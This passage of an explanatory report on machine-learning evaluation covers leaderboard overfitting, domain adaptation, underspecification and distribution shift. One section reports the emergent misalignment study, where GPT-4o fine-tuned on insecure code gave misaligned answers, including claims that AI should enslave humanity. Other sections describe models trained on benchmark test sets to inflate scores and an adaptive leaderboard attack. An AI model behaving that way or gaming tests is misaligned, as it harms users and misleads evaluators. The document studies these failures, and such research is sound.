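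In simulations, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Under a version of the majority-vote attack adapted to exploit it, its error stayed within the range that chance alone would produce among k random submissions. Each time a random submission sets a record, the next record becomes less likely, so the attacker collects only a handful of useful submissions. A leaderboard that published every score to five decimal places, as the competition site Kaggle did, became badly biased.

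Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, and the Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle had. The contest had shown little overfitting, so the rerun tested whether the Ladder distorts an honest competition, and it did not. If the Ladder tracks each account separately, competitors can weaken its protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the required test data then grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

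Blum and Hardt point out that a developer who uses the test set only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the previous best is in effect simulating the Ladder algorithm. Careful developers may already do this, which is a plausible reason why repeated use of popular test sets has done less damage in practice than the worst case allows.

### Many criteria and many winners

That explanation relies on there being a single best model. Language models differ in safety, cost and accuracy on various tasks, and users weight these differently. A model that is unremarkable under one weighting can be the best under another. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies how much test data a benchmark needs when users can choose the weights.

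In their setting, a benchmark measures d criteria, each as a loss between 0 and 1. A weighting is a list of d non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and a model's overall loss is the weighted sum of its d average losses over the whole population. In each round, a developer submits a model, a user requests a weighting, and the benchmark estimates the lowest overall loss under that weighting among all models submitted so far. The developer and the user can both use all earlier answers when making their choices. A benchmark is valid if, with high probability, all k of its answers are within ε of the true values. With one criterion, this is the problem the Ladder addresses.

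Allouah and Duchi illustrate the difference with three models and two criteria:

| Model | Loss on criterion 1 | Loss on criterion 2 | Equal weights | All weight on criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Under equal weights, the second model beats the first by 0.1, and the third sets no record. But for a user who cares only about criterion 2, the third model beats the second by 0.3. A leaderboard with free weights therefore has one more record than one with equal weights.

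A benchmark can't solve this by running an ordinary Ladder on whatever weighting the current user requests. Suppose the benchmark holds a model with losses (0, 1) on two criteria, and another arrives with losses (1, 0) while a user is asking about criterion 1. The new model does worse on that criterion, so the Ladder ignores it. If the next user asks about criterion 2, the ignored model is better by the widest possible margin.

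How much data a benchmark needs depends on what Allouah and Duchi call frontier capacity, the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each new profile can beat all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some allowed weighting of the criteria. With one criterion and a margin of 0.1, the sequence has at most 11 profiles. With ten criteria and users who ask about only one at a time, it has at most 101. If users can mix the criteria freely, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

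Each new record can reveal information about the hidden test cases. In the proof, the analyst prepares a sequence of profiles in which every new model is sure to be the best under some known weighting. The analyst then encodes a question about the test cases in each model by shifting all its losses slightly, by an amount that depends on the answer. Because the new model always wins, the benchmark has to report its loss, and the analyst subtracts the known part to get the answer. A benchmark meant to report only winners therefore has to answer a series of adaptive questions, which takes much more data.

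For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the required number of test cases is of the order of

- log k, for any fixed number of criteria d;
- √k, once d is at least some constant times log k.

In between, the amount of data needed to handle adaptive submissions grows exponentially with d. Increasing the number of submissions, k, from 1,000 to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. The data requirement reaches √k even if the benchmark reports only an approximately best model, without scores, and even if the users' weightings are known in advance. Allouah and Duchi also give an algorithm, the Frontier Ladder, that needs as little data as the theory permits, up to constants and logarithmic factors. It keeps a new profile only if the profile is clearly better under at least one allowed weighting, and it adds noise to both that decision and the profiles it keeps.

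The result assumes the worst possible benchmark and the cleverest possible analyst, and it leaves the constants unspecified, so the operator of a five-criterion leaderboard can't use it to calculate how many questions to write.

### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi therefore tried an attack on archived results from four benchmarks: HELM Capabilities, LiveBench, HELM Lite and the Open LLM Leaderboard. They split each benchmark's questions into three parts and used one part to pick two models that made different mistakes. They then created thousands of "routers", each using a random rule to choose which of the two models answered each question. The routers differed only by luck, like the random lists in Blum and Hardt's attack.

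The simulated attacker submitted the routers to one of two versions of a leaderboard built on another part of the questions. The single-score version showed a router's overall result only if the router set a new record. The multi-criteria version showed a router's results on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. The attacker then built a final router by majority vote among the rules that this feedback had shown to be useful. The final router's performance on the remaining questions showed how good it really was.

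Allouah and Duchi ran 250 trials per benchmark, with 2,048 routers on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. The score gap in the table is the 90th percentile, across trials, of the largest difference that arose in each trial between the published best result and the best result on the remaining questions. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the leaderboard's questions but not on the remaining ones.

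| Benchmark | Score gap, multi-criteria | Score gap, single score | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

None of the final routers ranked first on the remaining questions in any trial. A single score protected much better against false winners on HELM Lite, but on LiveBench it still produced one in three out of four trials. This version of single-score feedback reported every new record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the share of false winners fell to 8.4% with a single score and to 66.8% with multi-criteria feedback. Requiring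 larger improvements can also hide real ones.

These figures show what an attacker could do, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem. Few developers submit 32,768 random mixtures of two existing models. Most try far fewer ideas, which they have independent reasons to believe in, and the profiles of real models may vary too little to produce long sequences of records. But a high rank is now worth a lot of money, so developers have a reason to exploit the feedback. Measuring how often the problem occurs would require tracing which comparisons influenced later models and checking the resulting gains on new questions. Until that is done, good experience with single-score leaderboards is weak evidence that detailed ones are equally safe to reuse.

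### Test cases from one distribution, use on another

Even a test set that nobody has reused gives no direct guarantee about an unseen distribution. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between an average and its expected value, and a shift in distribution changes that expected value. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the standard bound fails because the inequality does not hold across domains.

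The best-known replacement comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers models that answer yes or no and belong to some class H, such as all linear classifiers. Write S for the training distribution and T for the unseen one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the class satisfies

error on T ≤ error on S + ½D + 4√( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ) + λ

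| Term | Meaning | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on S | How often h is wrong on the training distribution | Labelled cases from S |
| ½D | Take any two models in the class and measure how often they disagree on the sample from S and on the sample from T. This is the largest difference between the two rates. | Unlabelled cases from S and T |
| Square root | An allowance for chance in estimating D from m cases per distribution. The number v, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. | None beyond those m cases |
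| λ | The lowest total error, on S plus on T, of any single model in the class | Labelled cases from S and T |

The proof compares h with h*, the model with the lowest total error on S and T. On T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½D more often on T than on S, apart from the allowance for chance, and on S they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on T is therefore at most its error on S, plus ½D, plus λ (the sum of the errors of h* on S and T), plus the allowance. For example, a model with a 5% error on S, a ½D of 10 points and a λ of 4% has an error of at most 19% on T, plus the allowance.

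Estimating D requires no labels. A tester can train a classifier to tell cases from S and cases from T apart. If it does no better than guessing, that class of models can't distinguish the two distributions, and the better it does, the further apart the distributions are. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews of products ranging from books to kitchenware, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Their distance measure correlated well with the loss from training on one kind of product and testing on another.

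The actual numbers could not be used as a guarantee. For two kinds of product, the distance alone was well above one half, and the practical estimate gives a lower limit on D, whereas the bound needs an upper one. The allowance for chance is an even bigger problem. With a v of 1,601 for the classifiers and 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product, the square-root term is 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews of each kind.

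More unlabelled data would shrink the allowance for chance but would not reveal λ. Suppose a model detects a condition perfectly in X-rays from one hospital. A second hospital has the same mix of images, but its doctors define the condition differently and would label 20% of them the other way. The model's error on S is zero and so is D, but its error at the second hospital is 20%. No model can agree with both hospitals on the disputed images, so λ is at least 20%. The second hospital's unlabelled images would be the same if its doctors disputed none of them, so no calculation on those images can detect the disagreement.

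Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this. Estimating λ requires measuring error on T separately, and anyone with enough labelled data from T to do that accurately would not need to adapt a model from S. They assumed that λ was negligible for the reviews because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for most products. This assumption is reasonable, but it comes from knowledge of the subject rather than from the bound.

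Engineers have tried to shrink the bound by training networks whose internal features look the same on S and T. This reduces D but can increase λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that researchers usually assume λ is tiny, but cites a finding that the lowest joint error was much higher with features trained this way than with those of an ordinary pretrained network. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) says more generally that reducing the divergence may not be enough if no model in the class does well on both distributions.

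Other bounds avoid λ but still depend on the missing labels. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes one that replaces λ with a cross-domain error, which measures how wrong the correct labelling rule for one distribution would be on the other. Computing this error also requires knowing how the labels on T relate to those on S.

A modest number of labelled cases from T is often more useful than any of these bounds. Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly, whatever data the model was trained on. With 500 independent cases, we can measure a fixed model's accuracy on T to within about 6 points without estimating D or λ.

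### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems apply to an extreme case of the problem of missing labels. Suppose there are ten possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the training data contain seven of them. The other three have eight possible combinations of answers. Whatever a model predicts, it gets all three right in one of the eight cases, two right in three cases, one right in three cases and none right in one. If all eight cases are equally likely, the model gets half of the missing answers right on average, so a sophisticated learning method does no better on them than coin flips.

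*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a version about single tasks. If there are enough possible inputs compared with the training sample, then for any learning algorithm there is a task that some rule performs without error, but on which the algorithm has at least a one-in-ten chance of an error rate of 10% or more.

These theorems do not show that learning is impossible. The average gives the same weight to every possible way of assigning answers, and in most of those assignments the answers for similar inputs are unrelated. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning is possible only if one excludes such artificial cases. Most learning methods exclude them implicitly, for example by favouring smooth functions. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) considers two scientists who use different methods to choose from the same set of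 algorithms. It is hard to construct tasks on which the apparently worse method does better, but the theorem implies that, weighted by performance, there are as many of these as tasks on which it does worse.

The theorems limit what anyone can promise about a learning algorithm before knowing anything about the task. They do not weaken the guarantee for held-out data either, because a held-out test measures one finished model on one actual task, and Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible assignment of answers, including the artificial ones.

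The theorems do rule out any guarantee about unfamiliar inputs that rests on the training data alone. In the pendulum example, the three measurements are compatible with any period at 4 m. A modeller who prefers the power law at that length has to rely on physics or measure a longer pendulum.

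## Experiments that retrain models under controlled conditions

Theory doesn't guarantee how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, but an experiment can show how a particular change in training affects that behaviour. The researcher trains a model several times, changing one thing about the training between runs, and compares the results on fitted and held-out tests. If two sets of runs differ in only one respect, any difference in their results must be due to that respect or to chance. Released models differ in size, data and training method, so comparing them can show which scores are correlated but rarely why.

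Changing only one thing takes some care. Removing part of the training data also makes the training set smaller, so a good experiment includes a control model that loses the same amount of data at random. The researcher also has to repeat each kind of run, because two runs on identical data usually end with different parameters. With r runs of each kind,

effect = mean score with the change − mean score without it

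standard error ≈ s × √(2/r)

where s is the standard deviation between runs that differ only by chance. If s is 2 points, five runs of each kind give a standard error of about 1.3 points. That is enough to establish an effect of 10 points but not an effect of 1 point.

Controlled retraining can identify a cause of a failure, but it can't show how common the failure is in released systems, because researchers pick changes they expect to matter and often make them more extreme than any developer would.

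### Models that differ only in their random seed

Neural network training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another, so if a property of the finished model depends on the seed, the rest of the training procedure does not determine that property.

In the 2022 journal version of their study, D'Amour and colleagues use "pipeline" to mean the full procedure of training and validating a model. They call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct models that do equally well on the ordinary test.

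A model with two parameters shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct answer y always equals an input x₁, and a second input x₂ also equals x₁ throughout the training distribution. The model is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its average squared error is

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² × average of x₁²

Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore give zero error on the training data and on held-out data from the same distribution. The error is equally sensitive to both weights, so each training step changes them by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

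| | Weights at the start | Weights after training | Ordinary test error | Prediction when x₂ is always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 30% too low |
| Seed B | −0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 80% too low |

No amount of ordinary held-out data could separate these two models. A single case in which x₁ and x₂ differ would do it.

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the same experiment with real networks. The researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 models, a standard type of image classifier, on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed. The models performed practically equivalently on the ordinary test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers then tested them on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as pixelation and motion blur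 to those images. On some corruptions, performance varied between seeds by orders of magnitude more than on the ordinary test.

A large ratio like this can still mean a small difference in accuracy. If ordinary accuracy varies by a tenth of a percentage point, ten times as much variation is only one point, though a hundred times as much is ten. Small test sets can also raise the ratio, because their scores vary more by chance. This can't explain the ImageNet-C result, because the corrupted test sets are made from the same images as the ordinary one.

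More training data did not remove the effect. The team saw a similar pattern when they varied only the seed for the final stage of training of BiT-L, a larger model that had already been trained on 300 million images.

The team also tested two medical pipelines. One detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and its stress test used images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance on these images varied more between seeds than one would expect from the ordinary test. The other pipeline recognises common skin conditions. Its overall performance was stable across seeds, but its performance on patients with particular skin types varied. Two training runs could therefore produce models with the same overall score that perform poorly on different groups of patients.

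In other fields, the seed affected what a model relied on. Language models built on BERT varied in how much they relied on correlations between gender and occupation. Models that predict acute kidney injury from health records varied in how much they used signs of how the hospital operates rather than of the patient's physical condition. In models that predict disease risk from genes, underspecification affected how well the predictions carried over to other populations.

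If underspecification leaves 50 models equally accurate on the ordinary test, a developer can keep the one that does best on the stress test without losing ordinary accuracy. Choosing a model this way means the stress test is no longer held out. D'Amour and Heller recommend specifying stress tests for any pipeline meant for real use, and expect the requirements to need repeated revision.

### Telling underspecification from a mismatch

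A model can also fail because the wrong behaviour scores well on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural mismatch between training and use, and treat it as a separate cause of failure.

A small change to the two-parameter example produces a mismatch. Suppose x₂ still equals y exactly in the training data, but x₁ is now a noisy measurement of y. The lowest error is at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and training from any seed will end up there if it runs long enough. If x₂ is missing when the models are used, all of them fail completely. Retraining with another seed won't help, because the behaviour the user needs has a higher error on the training distribution.

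Results from several seeds can help tell the two causes apart. The scores below are invented for illustration, and all ten models score 90% on the ordinary test.

| | Stress-test accuracy of five seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline 1 | 85, 62, 74, 88, 57 | 73.2% |
| Pipeline 2 | 61, 60, 62, 60, 61 | 60.8% |

Pipeline 1 is clearly underspecified, because it can produce a model that scores 88% on the stress test, and the ordinary test gives no reason to prefer that model to the one that scores 57%. The results of pipeline 2 suggest a mismatch but don't prove one. In the original two-parameter example, if every run had started with both weights at zero, all of them would have ended with both weights at 0.5 and made predictions 50% too low when x₂ was absent. Varying the seed would not have revealed the better weights that fit the data equally well. To look for such alternatives, a researcher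 has to vary something else as well, such as the form of the model or the way training starts.

The two causes also need different remedies. If the cause is underspecification, the developer can add a requirement without reducing ordinary accuracy. A mismatch requires the developer to change the training data or accept a worse fit to them. Many real failures probably involve both causes, so performance drops for every seed, but by different amounts.

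### Seeds and claims that one method is better

Variation between seeds also affects the comparison of two methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, cites an earlier estimate that 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers (outlining an organ or tumour, for instance) had more than a 5% probability of falsely claiming to outperform another method. That estimate did not include variation between seeds. The 2025 paper adds it and uses simulations to calculate how much more evidence a claim then needs.

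Suppose the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 1.2 points from the choice of test cases, as it did for models A and B, and each method's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| What the claim is about | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| These two finished models | 1.2 | 2.4 points |
| The two methods, one run each | √(1.2² + 1² + 1²) = 1.9 | 3.6 points |
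| The two methods, five runs each | √(1.2² + 2/5) = 1.4 | 2.7 points |

A larger test set would reduce only the 1.2. Reducing the rest takes more training runs, which may be too expensive for a large model. The variation between seeds matters to a researcher who claims that the method is better, but not to a buyer who wants to use one of the finished models.

### Nine benchmarks in training and one left out

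Changing the training data can have a much larger effect than changing the seed. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to cheat on HELM Lite, a public suite of ten tests called scenarios. They trained six versions of the older models BART, T5 and GPT-2, all with fewer than 250 million parameters, on the test questions and answers.

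In one experiment, each model trained on only one of ten scenarios. A six-layer version of BART trained on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scored 89.7% on it, higher than any model on the public leaderboard in May 2025. It scored below 3% on each of the nine other scenarios.

In the other experiment, each model was trained on nine of the ten scenarios and then tested on all ten. Most scores on the nine training scenarios were between 80% and 100%, and they were usually higher than the best leaderboard model's scores. The table gives the scores on the scenario left out of training.

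| Scenario left out | Best leaderboard model | BART, 12 layers | BART, 6 layers | T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 23.4 |
| MedQA | 86.3 | 21.5 | 0.4 | 20.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 97.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| LegalBench | 75.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NarrativeQA | 80.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| WMT (translation) | 26.2 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 95.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
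| MATH | 92.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| NQ-Open | 82.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 75.8 |
| NQ-Closed | 50.2 | 71.4 | 14.9 | 77.8 |

The effect of training on a scenario can be measured by comparing a model's scores on that scenario with and without it in the training data. The six-layer BART scored 88.5% on MMLU in the run that left out OpenBookQA, and 8.8% in the run that left out MMLU. The two runs shared eight other scenarios, so nearly all of the 80-point difference must come from training on the MMLU test set.

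The near-zero scores reflect more than a lack of knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. T5-base was close to that, but a model that scores 0.4% is probably not giving valid options at all. Training on nine other answer formats may have taught it to reply in the wrong form. If so, part of the drop comes from failing to follow the test's format, and scores for the same models before the extra training would help show how much.

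The last two rows are an exception, probably because NQ-Open and NQ-Closed both use Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine. Only one version supplies a passage containing the answer, but a model that has memorised answers from one version can reuse them in the other. This is probably how T5-base scored 77.8% on a scenario it had supposedly never seen, when the leaderboard's best score was 50.2%. Leaving a named benchmark out of the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that its questions are absent. The six-layer BART benefited much less, and the overlap alone doesn't explain why.

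GPT-2's results are less reliable. It scored 96.7% on translation when that scenario was left out, higher than the 92% to 94% it scored in runs that included it. In the same table, six of its other nine scores match those of T5-base to two decimal places, which suggests a copying mistake. Other GPT-2 tables also share some entries with T5-base.

Hasan and colleagues call this a worst case, unlikely to reflect typical practice. The experiment shows that a model can lead on nine public tests and be useless on a tenth, so high scores on many benchmarks can't by themselves rule out memorisation. The experiment did not test larger models, and large commercial models, unlike these, have learned from a great variety of text.

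### A weather model without strong cyclones

Removing data also tests whether a model can extend what it learned from ordinary cases to more extreme ones. Weather suits this test because the same physical laws govern weak and strong storms. A model that had learned those laws from weak storms might also forecast strong ones.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere a few hours ahead. Forecasters extend the forecast by feeding each prediction back into the network. "Gray swans" are physically possible events so rare that they do not appear in the historical record.

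The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, for the years 1979 to 2015. The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by air pressure at sea level, which is lower at the centre of stronger cyclones. They removed every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the samples, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. They made three other reduced training sets for comparison, then trained five models with different seeds on the full set and on each of the four reduced sets. They tested all 25 models on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

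| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of samples, with all strong cyclones kept | About as good |
| All samples with strong tropical cyclones | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Cyclones there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Cyclones there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

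The models in the second row control for training set size. They also lost a quarter of their data but forecast the storms about as well as the full version, so the smaller data set can't be the reason for the failure in the third row.

The failure is clearest for Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. For each training set, the researchers made 255 forecasts by running five models from 51 slightly different starting conditions. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on the full set or the random control reached Category 5, about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones showed the storm weakening, then slowly strengthening, and in none did the pressure fall below 980 hPa within five days. A forecaster who relied on these models would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

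The pattern was the same across all 20 Category 5 cyclones in the test period. If a forecast started while the storm was weak, the models trained without strong cyclones had some skill for the first day, but the intensification they predicted slowed sharply as the real storm passed 988 hPa. If a forecast started after the storm had passed 988 hPa, these models predicted that it would weaken, seemingly back towards the pressures in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

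Ordinary tests would have missed this. The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weak cyclones. They also did about as well on the tracks of strong cyclones, which depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

All five seeds failed in the same way, but this doesn't show that the data forced the failure. The training set contained no strong tropical cyclones, so the loss did not directly penalise a model for intensifying them correctly or for failing to. The way the network learns seems to favour predictions close to values seen in training.

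Models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones could still apply what they learned from strong cyclones in other basins, and for three of the 13 Western Pacific storms they did about as well as the full version. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly include location, which might have tied the models to particular regions. The remaining gap may be because the training data contained fewer strong cyclones.

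Training on low pressures alone was not enough, however. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water vapour, so the relation between wind and pressure differs. The models could therefore apply what they had learned to similar storms in other places, but not to a different kind of storm with similar pressures. A tester who compared only the range of pressures in the training and test data would have wrongly concluded that the Category 5 cyclones were similar to the training cases.

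The researchers also checked a held-out property. In a real cyclone, above the layer of air that rubs against the surface, the forces on the rotating air nearly balance:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, g the acceleration of gravity and f a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. For a wind of 60 m/s at 50 km from the centre, the pressure surface must rise outward by about 7.6 metres per kilometre. The ERA5 data satisfy this balance, but the forecasts did not within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the model had seen strong cyclones in training. The full version could therefore forecast intensity fairly well without getting this relation right, so the missing balance can't by itself explain why the other version failed.

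Sun and colleagues had the resources to retrain only one kind of model and could only speculate that others would behave similarly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three more recent models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two AI models in its operational setting improved on a leading conventional system, and by one measure of probabilistic forecasts their relative gains were larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. These tests measure how well finished models forecast cyclones, whereas the removal experiment shows what happens when a storm is stronger than anything comparable in training. Even the original FourCastNet did fairly well when its training data included strong cyclones.

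### Insecure code and unrelated answers

The last experiment trains a finished model on more data instead of removing data. Companies often fine-tune a language model for a task, which means training it further on a small set of examples, and then test whether it has improved at that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues investigated what else fine-tuning changes, in 2025 work that *Nature* published in January 2026.

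Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a Japanese press summary of their article, describes the results.

| | Original GPT-4o | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Rarely | Over 80% of the time |
| Misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions | 0% | About 20% |

"Misaligned" here means contrary to what the developers intended, and often harmful. When the fine-tuned model was asked for philosophical reflections, its answers included the claim that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. It sometimes answered other questions with harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

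The first row of the table shows the fitted behaviour and the second shows a held-out property. The rise from 0% to 20% is large, but the rate could be higher or lower on a different set of questions. Even on the questions used here, most of the fine-tuned model's answers were not misaligned, so a tester who asked only a few could easily have missed the problem. At a rate of 20%, five independent answers would all look normal about a third of the time.

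The effect also depended on the model, so the rate for one model is a poor guide to the rate for another. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that Betley and colleagues reported the strongest effects in two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

In one control, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. Another control used insecure code requested for an educational purpose, such as flawed examples for teaching. This did not produce the effect either, so the flaws alone cannot explain it. The effect seems to depend on the combination of insecure code and a context in which writing it would be harmful.

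Researchers disagree about how the behaviour spreads. According to an English summary from Nature Asia, Betley and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that behaviour, which then appears in other tasks, though they say the mechanism remains unclear. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the change as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. The controls suggest that not all narrow fine-tuning causes this erosion, since secure code and educational examples did no comparable damage. They are consistent with harmful examples in particular undoing the safety training. Fine-tuning a model that never had safety training could help separate the explanations. If its answers to unrelated questions also became more harmful, erosion could not be the whole explanation.

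The effect also resembles underspecification. A model could fit the insecure examples by learning to write flawed code when someone asks for code, or by learning to behave harmfully in general. Both behaviours fit the examples because they contain only requests for code. An educational context makes general harmfulness a less natural explanation. A developer could add good answers to ordinary questions to the fine-tuning data, which would penalise general harmfulness directly. Testing for misalignment would then require questions that are not in that data.

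## Scores of many models on old and new data

Researchers have also scored large numbers of existing models on both old and new data, which shows how often the two scores disagree outside experiments designed to produce failures. Much of this evidence supports relying on the old score, because in many cases the model that scores best on the old test also scores best, or nearly best, on the new one.

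### Rebuilding two test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, often tuning their models on the test images. Recht and colleagues drew candidate images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. This gave them 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

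Every model tested did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When models were allowed five guesses per image, the best score fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best ImageNet model dropped to third place and the fourth-placed model rose to first, though both scored 72.2% on the new images.

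Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

Here A is the model's true accuracy on the distribution behind the old test, and B is its true accuracy on the distribution behind the new one. The first part includes any overfitting to the old test images, the second is the effect of the distribution shift, and the third is random variation from the choice of new images. With 10,000 images, that variation is only about one point, so it can't explain the drop.

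The scores of a single model can't separate overfitting from a distribution shift, but the scores of many models can help. If years of tuning had inflated the old scores, the later and better models should have benefited most, and their lead should shrink on the new images. Instead it grew. In percentages, the scores lie close to two straight lines:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

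Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images are slightly harder and that overfitting explains little of the drop. As evidence, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest images from their candidate pool.

### The probit scale

A slope of 1.69 seems to say that better models are also more robust, because they lose fewer points. But their error rates grow by a larger factor. These are four of the CIFAR-10 models, with the last two columns calculated from their accuracies:

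| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Error rate multiplied by | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet (the best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 2.5 | 0.47 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 1.9 | 0.45 |

The probit scale converts an accuracy into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, because those shares of the area under the curve lie to the left of these positions. Suppose the difficulty of images follows a bell curve, and a model gets an image right whenever its ability exceeds the image's difficulty. The probit of its accuracy then measures its ability. Making every image harder by the same amount therefore lowers every model's probit by the same amount.

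The four models fit this description well. Their accuracies fell by between 2.9 and 12.5 points, but their probits all fell by about 0.45. On this scale, the better models were about as robust as the others, and most of the slope of 1.69 comes from percentages being compressed near 100%. The conclusion about overfitting still holds, because overfitting should have made the most heavily tuned models fall further than the rest, and they did not. Overfitting that inflated every model's score equally would look the same as harder images, but it is difficult to see why an old method and the latest network would benefit equally.

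### Contests with a hidden final test

Kaggle contests offer a more direct test of overfitting. Contestants see their scores on a public test set throughout the contest, but the final ranking uses their scores on a private test set. If both sets are random parts of the same data, neither is harder except by chance, so a systematic drop from public to private scores suggests overfitting to the public set.

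In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in 120 contests. To their surprise, they found "little evidence of substantial overfitting", although contestants had repeatedly checked their progress against the public set. The contests covered many kinds of data and models, so the result does not depend on the habits of image researchers.

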